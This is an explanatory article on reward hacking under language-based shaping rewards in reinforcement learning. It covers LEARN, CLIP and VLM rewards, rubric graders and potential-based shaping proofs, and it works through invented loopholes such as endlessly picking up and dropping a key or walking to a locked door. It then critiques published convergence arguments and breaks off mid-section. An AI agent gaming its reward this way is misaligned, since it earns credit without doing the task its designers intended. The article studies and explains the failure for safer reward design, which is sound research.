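# Reward hacking through language-based shaping rewards

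## What language-based shaping rewards are and what it means to exploit them

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a game-playing program, a robot controller or a language model learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more numerical reward. A language-based shaping reward comes from a model that compares the agent's behaviour with a text, such as an instruction or a checklist, and rewards the agent for matching it while the task is still under way. These rewards help when the reward for finishing the task comes too rarely to learn from. But an agent can exploit them by learning behaviour that keeps earning them without ever finishing the task, which is a form of reward hacking.

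### Why agents need rewards on the way

At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and may pay a reward. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and training changes it. One attempt at a task produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to end. Training aims for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

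G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds only 0.37 to the return, so the agent gets a higher return if it earns the same reward sooner.

The first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge shows why this can fail. The player steers a small figure past ladders, a rope and a rolling skull to a key, and then out through a locked door. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, took instructions for the room from game forums. In paraphrase they run:

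1. Go down the ladder and walk right along the conveyor belt.
2. Jump to the yellow rope, and from there to the platform on the right.
3. Climb down the next ladder, wait for the skull and jump over it.
4. Climb the ladder at the left end and jump for the key.
5. Return to the start and leave through the door on the left.

Montezuma's Revenge gives the agent no reward until it gets the key, which researchers call a sparse reward. Falling from a platform or touching the skull kills the character. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it reaches the key only if it happens to get through every earlier stage in a row. The chances multiply: if each of five stages had a one-in-ten chance, the agent would succeed about once in 100,000 tries. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) reports that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. In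 *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa ran A3C, a leading algorithm at the time, for 72 hours and more than 200 million frames. The trained agent consistently scored 0, mostly because it died almost immediately.

Go-Explore, the method described in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), returns to places it has already reached and explores from there. It far surpassed earlier algorithms on this game. But most tasks still have the same structure, with one reward at the end of a long chain of steps, and the usual remedy is to add rewards along the way, called shaping rewards. *PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020) notes that dense rewards are easier to learn from than sparse ones but harder to design.

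Kaplan and colleagues tried hand-coded shaping first. When they rewarded the agent for reaching chosen spots in the Montezuma room, it consistently got out of the room. In the simpler game Breakout, they rewarded the agent for keeping the paddle under the ball and penalized it for losing lives. Early on, this agent scored more than three times as much as one trained without shaping, but after 100,000 rounds of training it played worse. The ball speeds up later in the game, and staying underneath it stops being a good strategy. So a shaping reward can encourage a good strategy for the beginning of a task that works badly later, even when no language is involved.

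### How a text becomes a number

Describing the desired behaviour in language could replace designing shaping rewards by hand, since anyone can write "climb down the ladder". A computer then has to calculate a numerical reward from the sentence and the agent's behaviour, which it can do in several ways.

A match classifier is a neural network trained on matching and mismatched pairs of behaviour and description. It outputs the probability of a match, and the reward rises with that probability. LEARN, introduced in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019), works this way, as does its successor PixL2R, which takes in video of a robot arm from three viewpoints.

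Other methods measure the similarity of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text or image. CLIP, a vision-language model (VLM), maps pictures and sentences into the same space, placing a picture close to a fitting caption. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) set the reward at each step to the cosine of the angle between the task sentence's embedding u and the current image's embedding v, which is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). Single sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" were enough to teach a simulated humanoid five of the eight tasks they tried.

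A reward can also be built from a language model's comparisons instead of its scores. *Motif* (2023) uses a language model to compare pairs of short messages from the game NetHack and pick the one that suggests more progress. For example, it picks a message about a staircase over "It's solid stone." A reward function fitted to many such choices then scores each message the agent encounters. These functions are commonly fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one item to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores.

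Researchers can ask a recent VLM directly how far a task has progressed or whether it is done. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), the model answers in text, and a fixed parser extracts either a progress value between 0 and 1 or a verdict of done or not done. *VLAW* (2026) uses a VLM to judge robot attempts from 16 video frames. The VLM's plain yes-or-no answers marked too many failed attempts as successes, so the method counts an attempt as a success only when the model gives the word "yes" a probability above 0.8.

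A language model can also write the reward as a program. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a one-sentence goal and a Python description of the environment, and it returned code that computes a reward from quantities such as the positions of objects. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, this code did about as well as code written by experts, or better. The agent may still fail or reach the goal in an unintended way, so Xie and colleagues show a person videos of the result and use the person's comments to revise the code.

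For language models in training, the behaviour is itself text. A process reward model scores each step of a line of reasoning. A rubric lists criteria c₁ to c_K, and a grader, often another language model, scores each one. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum, r = w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K, where s_k is the score on criterion k and w_k its weight. If the five Montezuma instructions were a rubric with equal weights, an agent that fulfilled four of them would get 0.8 without leaving the room. This partial credit has much the same effect as a shaping reward, although a rubric applied only at the end is not strictly one.

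These models make two kinds of mistake, and *RoboReward* (2026) reports both from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM for robotics. The model gave five out of five to a robot that was still holding a monkey above the towel where it belonged. This is a false positive, a reward for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction. During training, such errors reinforce the wrong behaviour. The model also gave two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as told. False negatives like this one weaken the training signal for the right behaviour.

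False positives often come from behaviour that follows only part of an instruction. Huang and colleagues treat an instruction as a set of constraints on actions, on states (including the objects in them) and on order. A trajectory that meets only some of these constraints is partially matched. For example, jumping on the spot while the skull is at the other end of the platform meets only the action part of the third instruction. A network that learned by gradual adjustment tends to give partial matches a reduced reward when they should get none. No single cut-off cleanly separates them from true matches that the model scored a little low.

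How much this matters depends on how the score is used. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 reward models for robots, argues that shaping demands the most from a reward model. Choosing the best of several finished attempts requires only that the model rank them correctly. In shaping, the policy optimises against the reward and tends to drift towards cases where motion or appearance doesn't match the state of the task.

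### LEARN, the founding method

For LEARN, Goyal and colleagues cut 20 recordings of people playing Montezuma's Revenge into 2,708 three-second clips. Crowd workers wrote instructions for the clips. After filtering, 6,870 instructions remained, with their spelling mistakes uncorrected.

The classifier receives an action-frequency vector rather than images of the screen. The vector has one entry for each of the game's 18 actions, giving the fraction of time steps on which the player used that action. If a player pressed "down" on 60 of 100 steps and "right" on the other 40, the vector has 0.6 and 0.4 in those two entries and 0 elsewhere. For positive examples, Goyal and colleagues paired the vector from a stretch of play with the description of that stretch. For negative examples, they paired the vector with a different description, or the description with a random vector. They trained the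 network to assign a probability to each of two classes, RELATED and UNRELATED.

During training, LEARN recomputes the vector fₜ at every step from all the actions the agent has taken so far in the attempt. It then forms a score, or potential, from the two class probabilities, and pays the discounted change in that score:

φ(fₜ) = p_RELATED(fₜ) − p_UNRELATED(fₜ)

R_lang(fₜ) = γφ(fₜ) − φ(fₜ₋₁)

If γ is 0.99 and the score rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the agent receives 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.394. If the score then drops back to 0.2, the agent loses 0.402, slightly more than it gained. Goyal and colleagues prove that the original task's optimal policy remains optimal when language rewards of this form are added. The agent's total reward is the task reward plus λ times the language reward, with λ tuned on other tasks.

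They tested the method on 15 tasks from the game. Each task gave the agent a reward of 1 for getting from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Every agent trained for 500,000 steps. Agents with only the task reward completed 903 episodes on average, and agents with the language reward completed 1,529, which is 69 per cent more (the paper gives the gain as 60 per cent). With the language reward, learning was significantly faster on 11 tasks and slower on one, with no clear difference on the other three. The final policies were better on eight tasks and indistinguishable on seven.

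The language reward hurt performance on only one task. One description of that task was "Jump once then down", but the reward hardly correlated with the plain jump action (0.07) and correlated much more strongly with moving left (0.51), which the description does not mention. Goyal and colleagues suspect the word "jump" caused this, because people use it for jumping on the spot, to the left and to the right, and players rarely jump without also moving.

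A frequency vector also omits the order of actions and the agent's surroundings. Fifty steps right followed by fifty down give the same vector as fifty down followed by fifty right, though in the Montezuma room one of these sequences may end in a fall. An agent that pushes left against a wall builds up the same fraction of "left" actions as one that walks left to the door. Goyal and colleagues list both omissions among the things to improve, and PixL2R replaced action counts with sequences of images.

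The experiment is good evidence that even a crude language reward can speed up learning on short tasks. However, it was not designed to find loopholes, and its baseline was an agent with no other help in exploring. Huang and colleagues found that language rewards can slow learning when compared with a stronger exploration method.

### What counts as exploiting the reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the term. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance by the true reward. Here the proxy is everything the agent receives, the task reward plus the shaping reward, and the true reward is the task reward alone. Write J for a policy's expected return in task reward and Ĵ for its expected return in the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and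 π′ such that

Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) while J(π′) < J(π).

The proxy gives a higher reward to the policy that is worse at the task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the existence of such a pair of policies does not determine which policy training will produce.

Other definitions are based on how training proceeds or what it produces. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats it as a signal of hacking when the proxy score rises from one update to the next while task performance falls. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as hacking when optimisation leaves it with less true reward than a base policy had. Both definitions are hard to apply to the Montezuma room, because an agent that has never found the key has a task reward of zero, which cannot fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also notes that an exploit can raise the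 proxy score without changing task quality. In sparse-reward tasks, the pattern to look for is a rising shaping reward while the number of completed attempts stays flat.

The same pattern can arise in two quite different ways, illustrated here with two invented reward schemes for the room. The task is to leave through the door, which earns a task reward of 1.

Suppose a reward model misclassifies hopping near the skull as jumping over it and gives a reward of 0.05 for every step of hopping. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, hopping forever is worth 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5. An agent at the door with the key can collect a reward of 1 and end the attempt, or go back and hop for 5. Hopping is therefore a loophole that earns more reward than finishing. Fixing it requires changing the rewards, because more training or wider exploration would only help the agent find the loophole more reliably.

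Now suppose the reward model gives 0.3 for each instruction it classifies as fulfilled, once per attempt and in any order. A complete run gives 5 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.5 before discounting. But the door in the fifth instruction is close to the start, so an agent can walk left to it straight away and collect 0.3, even though the door is locked and the key is far away. A complete run gives more than eight times as much reward, but the agent has never completed one. The loophole traps learning because each rewarded walk to the door makes the next one more likely and leaves fewer attempts for anything else. If this halves the chance of passing each of the five stages from one in ten to one in twenty, success drops from one try in 100,000 to one in 3.2 million. Huang and colleagues saw similar behavior when their simulated language reward ignored order, with agents repeatedly going for the door without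 the key.

Traps of this kind are older than language rewards. Researchers on exploration call a reward deceptive if following it leads to a dead end. In the journal version of the Go-Explore paper, Ecoffet and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that earns reward for getting closer to a refrigerator and so runs into a cul-de-sac. Better exploration can get an agent out of a trap, and a demonstration of the full route might too. To tell a trap from a loophole that earns more reward than finishing the task, someone can complete the task by hand or by script and compare that attempt's score with the agent's under the same reward function. If the completed attempt scores higher, the agent is trapped.

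Some researchers would call exploiting a loophole a hack only if it yields more reward than finishing the task. Irpan (2018), in an essay on the difficulties of deep reinforcement learning, takes "reward hacking" to imply a clever solution that gets more reward than the one the designer had in mind. Irpan treats getting stuck in a poor local optimum as a separate and much more common failure. For example, a simulated two-legged runner learned to fall forward, then to flip over, and finally to travel along on its back. Nothing was wrong with its reward, because running upright would have yielded more, but the agent did not find that solution.

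The narrower usage has the advantage of separating faults of the reward from faults of the search, but it fits language-based rewards less well. In the door example, the reward model does make an error, because it gives reward for an instruction that the agent has not fulfilled. Under the task reward alone, walking to the locked door would earn nothing. The definition by Skalse and colleagues also covers this case. A clumsy agent that completes one attempt in fifty and otherwise earns nothing averages 0.05 in total reward, while the door-walker averages 0.3, so the proxy ranks the policy that never finishes above the one that sometimes does. A policy that finished every time would score higher than both, but an agent early in training is not choosing among perfect policies. It seems best to use "reward hacking" for both situations and to say each time which one is meant.

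A reward can also be too weak to help, even if the agent isn't exploiting it. Rocamonde and colleagues found this in MountainCar, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. With the default line-drawing graphics, the CLIP reward was highest roughly at the top of the hill, but it was too uneven along the way to train an agent. After they added realistic textures to the hill and the car, and corrected the reward for image features unrelated to the goal, agents succeeded every time under most settings. They attributed the earlier failure to images too unlike the photographs CLIP had learned from. A success rate of zero therefore doesn't show that an agent is exploiting its reward. To show exploitation, researchers need evidence that the language reward was high, and they need to examine what the agent did to earn it.

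## Proofs about when intermediate rewards mislead an agent

Intermediate rewards can give an agent more reward for exploiting a loophole than for finishing the task, or they can leave finishing as the best policy but make that policy harder to find. Computer scientists settled much of the first problem in 1999. The proofs about learning speed are newer, and the proofs about language rewards have serious gaps.

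### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add rewards without changing the best policy. Their method starts from a potential, a function Φ that attaches a number to every state. A designer would normally choose higher numbers for states that look closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task reward plus

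F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent earns reward for moving to a state with a higher potential and loses that reward when it moves back. Goyal and colleagues gave LEARN's language reward this form.

To see why it works, add up the shaping rewards in an attempt of three steps, discounting later ones as usual:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₁) appears twice, once as +γΦ(s₁) and once as −γΦ(s₁), so it cancels. So does Φ(s₂). This is a telescoping sum, and over T steps it equals γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the attempt goes on forever and the potential is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

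The same reasoning works from any point in the middle of an attempt. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted task reward for taking action a in state s and then following the policy. With shaping, this becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, shaping doesn't change which action is best. The argument doesn't depend on how good the potential is. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) points out that a poor potential slows learning but doesn't change the set of best policies.

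Here is an invented example with γ = 0.9. An agent has to take a key to a door. It can pick up the key on the first step, carry it on the second and open the door on the third, which earns a task reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Suppose a language-based reward model also pays 0.5 every time the agent picks up the key, and the agent is free to drop it. If the agent picks the key up on every second step forever, it earns

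0.5 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63

Finishing on the third step earns 0.5 for the key and 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 for the door, a total of 1.31. Repeatedly picking up and dropping the key earns twice as much, so an agent that learns well will do that instead of finishing.

Now replace the bonus with a potential of 0.5 for holding the key and 0 for not holding it. Picking up the key pays 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. Dropping it pays 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and because this comes one step later it counts as −0.45. Each round of picking up and dropping is worth exactly 0. An agent that finishes gets 0.45 for the key, loses 0.05 for carrying it one step (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5), and on the last step receives the task reward of 1 and gives back 0.5:

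0.45 + 0.9 × (−0.05) + 0.81 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.81

The agent would have earned the same amount without shaping. The potential helps only by giving the agent a signal on the first step instead of the third.

Real attempts end, so γᵀΦ(s_T) isn't automatically zero. Müller and Kudenko credit Grześ (2017) with the condition that restores the guarantee for finite attempts: the potential of every final state must be zero. This includes failures as well as successes. Suppose the door is farther away, so that the agent can open it only on the twelfth step, which is worth 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31. The agent can also pick up the key and then jump straight into the skull, which kills it and ends the attempt on the second step. If the potential stays at 0.5 because the dead character still holds the key, this second route is worth 0.45 − 0.045 = 0.405, more than finishing. If the final potential is zero, the agent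 loses the 0.5 when it dies, and the route is worth nothing in total.

Goyal and colleagues' formula and proof for LEARN do not set the last potential to zero. Unless the programmer adds this reset, an agent that fails but uses the right mix of actions keeps part of its language reward. Müller and Kudenko include the reset in their definition of the potential.

Müller and Kudenko cite a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko, who showed that the guarantee holds even if the potential changes during training. This matters for language rewards because some systems keep retraining the reward model while the agent learns. The terms in the telescoping sum still cancel as long as the system subtracts the same number when the agent leaves a state that it added when the agent arrived. Suppose holding the key scores 0.5 when the agent picks it up, and an update has lowered the score to 0.2 by the time the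 agent drops it. The system must still subtract 0.5. If it subtracted only 0.2, the agent would keep 0.45 − 0.18 = 0.27 after discounting, for doing nothing useful.

### Rewards for progress and the "semantic trap"

Many reward models for robots estimate progress, a number that rises from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at the end. The obvious way to turn this into a reward is to use the change in progress at each step, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the discount factor γ. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, argue that this creates a "semantic trap", in which the agent gets the most reward by reaching a state with high progress and staying there instead of completing the task.

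Their proof also adds up the rewards of an attempt. Over T steps the total is

G = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻²Φ(s_{T−1})] + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T)

The potentials no longer cancel, because each one is added with a slightly larger weight than it is subtracted with. Tan and colleagues then let T grow without limit. The last term disappears, and the rest grows with the time the agent spends in high-progress states.

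That step is right for an attempt that never ends. But an agent that completes the task usually ends the attempt, and the last term is then its reward for reaching the goal, so dropping the term removes that reward. In the formula, the weights on s₁ to s_{T−1} add up to 1 − γᵀ⁻¹ and the last state has weight γᵀ⁻¹, so the weights sum to 1. Apart from the fixed −Φ(s₀), the total is therefore a weighted average of the progress in each state. The final state takes all the weight that later steps would have had, so ending an attempt at the goal gives the same total as staying there forever.

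Suppose an agent has progress 0.9 and is one step from the goal, with γ = 0.99. If it waits, its progress doesn't change and it earns 0 at every step. The formula gives the same total, −0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9 / 0.01 = 0. If the agent finishes at once, it earns −0.9 + 1 = 0.1. If it first waits for 100 steps, the 0.1 is discounted to about 0.04. So when the goal scores highest and ends the attempt, rewarding the change in progress gives the agent more for finishing than for waiting, and more the sooner it finishes.

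Leaving out the γ can still change the best policy, though in narrower circumstances than the proof suggests, such as when a step is risky. Suppose a robot at progress 0.9 has one step left, which succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves it stuck forever at progress 0.4. The robot gains 0.1 if it succeeds and loses 0.5 if it fails, so trying is better than stopping at 0.9 only if q is above five in six. Adding a task reward of 1 lowers that threshold to about 31 per cent, but under the task reward alone, trying would be better at any q above zero. The same is true with the potential-based form, because waiting forever and failing both give a total reward of −0.9, while success adds 1 to that.

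The same problem can arise when the robot must first lose progress, for example by removing a part so that it can refit it properly. The estimate may also be wrong. If a reward model gives a nearly finished state the same score as the goal, the robot earns no shaping reward for the last step, and only the task reward gives it an incentive to finish.

Giving the score itself as a reward at every step, however, does favour waiting. A robot that stays at progress 0.9 with γ = 0.99 collects 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 + … = 90. If it finishes at once, it gets at most 2, a score of 1 and a task reward of 1, and then the rewards stop. Tan and colleagues arrive at the same sum of 90, but their formula multiplies it by 1 − γ = 0.01, which reduces it to 0.9, below the 1 for finishing. Rewards based on raw image–text similarity often give a score at every step. This does little harm when the task is to hold a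 pose, such as kneeling, but it is risky when the task has an end.

In an ablation on real robots, Tan and colleagues found that success fell from 85.0 to 41.3 per cent without the potential-based form of the reward, and they reported agents stalling in "good-enough" states. Their proof could explain the stalling, but agents avoiding risky last steps or a flawed progress estimate would explain it equally well.

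### How learned language rewards lose the guarantee

Language-based rewards often fall outside the theorem even when their designers begin with it. A common reason is clipping, which means cutting off values outside a chosen range. Huang and colleagues set out to prove that a perfect language reward is potential-based. They let the potential be proportional to the number of the instruction the agent has reached, and pay

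F = Φ(now) − Φ(one step earlier) / γ

With γ = 0.99 and a potential equal to the instruction's number, the agent receives a penalty of about 0.04 for each step it waits at the fourth instruction, and about 1 for falling back to the third. But the experiment settings clip the language reward to between 0 and 1, which would reduce both penalties to zero, so the agent would keep the reward it had earned even after losing progress.

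In the key example, clipping brings the loophole back. Picking up the key still earns 0.45, but dropping it now has no penalty, so the loop is worth 0.45 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.37, while finishing is worth 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.26. A programmer might add the clip just because large negative rewards can make a neural network's training unstable, but the theorem depends on those negative rewards.

Bonuses that the agent can earn only once prevent endless loops, but they are not potential-based either. If the agent gets 0.5 for its first key and nothing for later ones, it gains nothing by dropping the key and picking it up again. But suppose the bonus is in a side room with no way out. Entering the room on the first step is worth 0.5, while reaching the real goal on the eighth step, for a reward of 1 discounted by 0.9 per step, is worth only 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, so the agent does better by entering the dead end.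 The designer could fix this by taking the bonus back at the end of the attempt, which amounts to using a potential that rises with the first pick-up and returns to zero in the final state.

Some systems cap the total reward for each instruction instead. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the 2023 paper, describes a procedure in which the VLM rewards similarity to the current instruction until the rewards total 2.0, then moves on to the next instruction. An agent standing in a wrong place that scores 0.5 per step reaches the cap in four steps. It keeps the 2.0, and the system treats the instruction as done.

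Ng, Harada and Russell proved their theorem for potentials that depend only on the state, but a text usually describes a stretch of behaviour. Whether an agent has "jumped over the skull", for example, depends on where it was a moment ago. LEARN's potential depends on all the agent's past actions, so two agents in the same place on the same screen can have different potentials.

Goyal and colleagues avoid this problem by adding to the state a count of how often the agent has taken each action, which makes the potential a function of the enlarged state. The counts don't affect the task reward or how the game responds to an action, so a policy that was best in the original game, and ignores the counts, is still best in the enlarged one. The enlarged game may also have other best policies that use the counts. The method works for any history-dependent reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in the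 enlarged state, but a plain bonus for a matching history doesn't have this form.

The agent may not see the counts, because the network that plays the game commonly gets only the last few images. The sum of the intermediate rewards still telescopes, since the terms cancel over the course of the attempt regardless of what the agent sees. But without the counts, the agent can't tell why the same action in the same place earns different rewards at different times, which makes its estimates of future reward noisier.

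In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) use a score computed from two camera images as the potential. They say that the guarantee does not apply because the images show only part of the true state. For instance, a gripper may hide the object it is holding, so that two different situations look the same and get the same score. They suggest giving the reward model a memory or the whole trajectory, so that its potential can depend on a belief state, which is the probability of each possible true state given everything seen so far. They cite earlier work by Eck and colleagues that recovers the guarantee in this setting.

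The warning seems stronger than it needs to be. A potential doesn't have to reflect everything about the state. One that gives every state the same number, for example, wouldn't help the agent but wouldn't mislead it either. If the image depends only on the scene, a score for the image is also a score for the state, and the terms cancel as before. Hidden information mostly makes the potential a worse guide. The problem is more serious if the images don't show that an attempt is over, because the system then can't reset the potential to zero.

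The guarantee also doesn't protect against a flawed task reward. Tan and colleagues wanted a robot to train without a person watching, so they treat the task as complete, and give the robot a task reward of 1, once the progress model's estimate reaches 0.95. The shaping then preserves the optimal policy for getting the estimate to 0.95. If the model gives a badly inserted plug an estimate of 0.95, leaving the plug that way is optimal under the task reward, and no choice of potential will change that.

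### Learning speed and partial matches

Two rewards can have the same best policy but differ enormously in how long an agent takes to find it. In Müller and Kudenko's design, the agent gives back its whole potential on the last step, so if the potential there were 1.5 and the task reward 1, it would receive −0.5 for completing the task. The total over the attempt would be correct, but an agent that had just stumbled on the goal would see a penalty for reaching it, which could slow its learning. Müller and Kudenko therefore keep the potential below 0.9, which leaves at least 0.1 for the final step.

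Huang and colleagues (2024) first argue that accurate intermediate rewards speed up learning. When nearly every attempt earns zero, the updates to the policy have no clear direction, so its parameters wander like a random walk. A random walk takes about D² steps to move a distance D from its starting point. If correct instructions divide that distance into shorter stretches of length d₁, d₂, …, and the agent learns them one by one, the total time is d₁² + d₂² + …, which is less than D². For example, a distance of 10 would take 100 steps in one stretch but 5 × 2² = 20 steps in five equal stretches.

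The calculation assumes that the instructions lie along a fairly direct path through the space of possible policies, which nobody can check in practice. It also counts the time a random walk takes to get a distance D away in any direction. In a space with as many dimensions as a neural network has parameters, often thousands or millions, a walk can travel that far again and again without coming near one particular point. So the result makes it plausible that good intermediate rewards help, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much.

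In 2023, Huang and colleagues gave the first formal account of the harder case, in which the rewards are partly wrong. They start from the policies that reach the goal, which they call acceptable, and assume that an instruction specifies some of these as preferred. They then use the trajectories of the preferred policies to derive the constraints on actions, states and order that separate full matches from partial ones.

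The instruction "wait for the skull and jump over it" sets three constraints. The agent must jump (action), be next to the skull (state), and jump after waiting (order). Each constraint can hold or fail, which gives one full match, one complete mismatch, and six partial matches. A reward model trained on clear matches and clear mismatches may have seen few examples of the partial ones.

The definition leaves some things open. It lists the actions and states that occur in good trajectories but doesn't say how many of them a new trajectory has to contain. For the order, Huang and colleagues turn to linear temporal logic, a formal language in which ◇ means "at some point" and □ means "always". Let p₁ stand for going down the ladder, p₂ for walking right on the conveyor belt and p₃ for falling off it. They translate an instruction to do the first two and avoid the third as

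◇(p₁ ∧ p₂) ∧ □¬p₃

Read strictly, this formula requires the agent to go down the ladder and walk along the belt at the same moment. To put the ladder first, it would have to be ◇(p₁ ∧ ◇p₂) ∧ □¬p₃. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's later argument, but it shows how easily even people can lose the order of events when they translate instructions into formulas.

### The 2023 argument about convergence

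From this definition Huang and colleagues argue that rewards for partial matches slow learning down. They consider an actor-critic algorithm, which has two parts. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from an action, and the actor makes actions with high estimates more likely. They divide policies into those that reach the goal (G), those that match the instruction partially and never reach the goal (L), and the rest, which earn nothing. Write P_G and P_L for the probabilities of the first two groups and R_G and R_L for their average returns. They take the critic's estimate to approach the overall average:

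Q ≈ P_L R_L + P_G R_G

Since the probabilities of the three groups add up to 1, P_L equals c − P_G, where c is 1 minus the probability of the rest. Substituting this gives the actor's update:

[c R_L + (R_G − R_L) P_G] ∇π(a|s)

Here ∇π(a|s) is the direction to change the network's parameters to make action a more likely in state s. Huang and colleagues interpret the part with R_G − R_L as pulling the agent towards the goal and the part with c R_L as making it deviate. Higher rewards for partial matches shrink the first part and increase the second, so learning should slow down. Huang and colleagues assume that R_G is larger than R_L, so finishing the task still earns the highest reward and the agent should, in principle, eventually learn to do it.

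The conclusion may well be true, but the derivation doesn't support it. Both parts in the square brackets multiply the same direction, ∇π(a|s). They add up to a single number that sets the size of the update, so neither part can point the update in a different direction. That number is P_L R_L + P_G R_G again, which grows as R_L rises, so the formula, taken literally, implies that false positive rewards make the updates larger.

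A deeper problem is that the derivation replaces the value of each action with the average return of the whole policy. An actor learns by comparing actions. If every action has the same estimated value, the updates to their probabilities cancel on average, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The formula would then predict no learning on average, with or without false positives.

The proof's assumptions don't fit together well either. The setup has deterministic policies, each with one trajectory, but the update requires a stochastic policy. The 2024 paper reprints a nearly identical version in an appendix and marks it as deprecated, after a reviewer identified it as problematic. The proof is now useful mainly as a statement of the intuition.

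A simpler model does show how a trap can form. Suppose an agent chooses between whole strategies. Strategy i has a preference θᵢ, its probability pᵢ is proportional to e^θᵢ, and it earns a return Rᵢ. Let J be the agent's average return. Gradient ascent, which follows the slope of J uphill, changes each preference at the rate

pᵢ(Rᵢ − J)

The agent's preference for a strategy grows at a rate equal to how often the agent tries it, multiplied by how much more it earns than the average. In the earlier example of the locked door in Montezuma's Revenge, a full run earned 2.5 and walking straight to the door earned 0.3. If the agent completes a run once in 100,000 attempts, walks to the door once in five, and otherwise earns nothing, its average return is about 0.06. The preference for the door then rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048, and the preference for finishing at 0.00001 × 2.44 = 0.0000244.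 The preference for the door grows about 2,000 times faster, although finishing earns far more.

Once the agent walks to the door in 99 per cent of attempts, a complete run happens only about once in eight million attempts, assuming the other strategies have all shrunk in proportion. With exact averages and unlimited time, the agent's preference for finishing would keep growing until it outweighed the others. But a real agent learns from a limited sample of attempts, and it learns nothing about finishing if none of them is a complete run.

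Huang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge a related limit. They cite work by Agarwal and colleagues showing that this kind of learning is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if attempts can begin in every possible state. Attempts at the game all begin in nearly the same place, so an agent can get stuck near the start.

### Over-estimates and under-estimates

The 2024 paper replaces the withdrawn proof with a claim about the two kinds of error. False positives, it argues, do more harm than false negatives. The argument relies on heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, a framework that Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan introduced in 2021. A heuristic h(s) is a guess at V*(s), the return that the best policy would earn from state s onwards. The agent trains on a modified problem, with the reward

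r + (1 − β)γh(s′)

and the shorter discount factor βγ, where β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 1 this is the original problem. At smaller values the agent relies more on the guess and looks less far ahead.

This is close to potential-based shaping. The modified problem has the same best policies as one with reward r + γh(s′) − h(s) and discount factor βγ. The shaping term uses γ but the agent discounts by βγ, so the potentials don't cancel. The reward for undiscounted progress had the same kind of mismatch. Huang and colleagues accept that the framework offers a weaker guarantee than potentials do. One remedy is to raise β to 1 during training, so that the agent finishes on the original problem. In the framework's original experiments, β stayed fixed in four of the five test environments and the results were still good, which Huang and colleagues call an enigma.

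Cheng and colleagues split the agent's shortfall, V*(s₀) minus what its policy really earns, into two parts. Regret measures how far the agent is from the best policy for the modified problem. Bias measures the harm from training on the modified problem instead of the original one. They prove that

bias ≤ (1 − β)γ(B₁ + B₂)

B₁ sums V* − h along the best policy's route, so it grows when the heuristic h is too low there. B₂ sums h − Ṽ* along the agent's own route, so it grows when h is too high there. Ṽ* is the best possible return in the modified problem.

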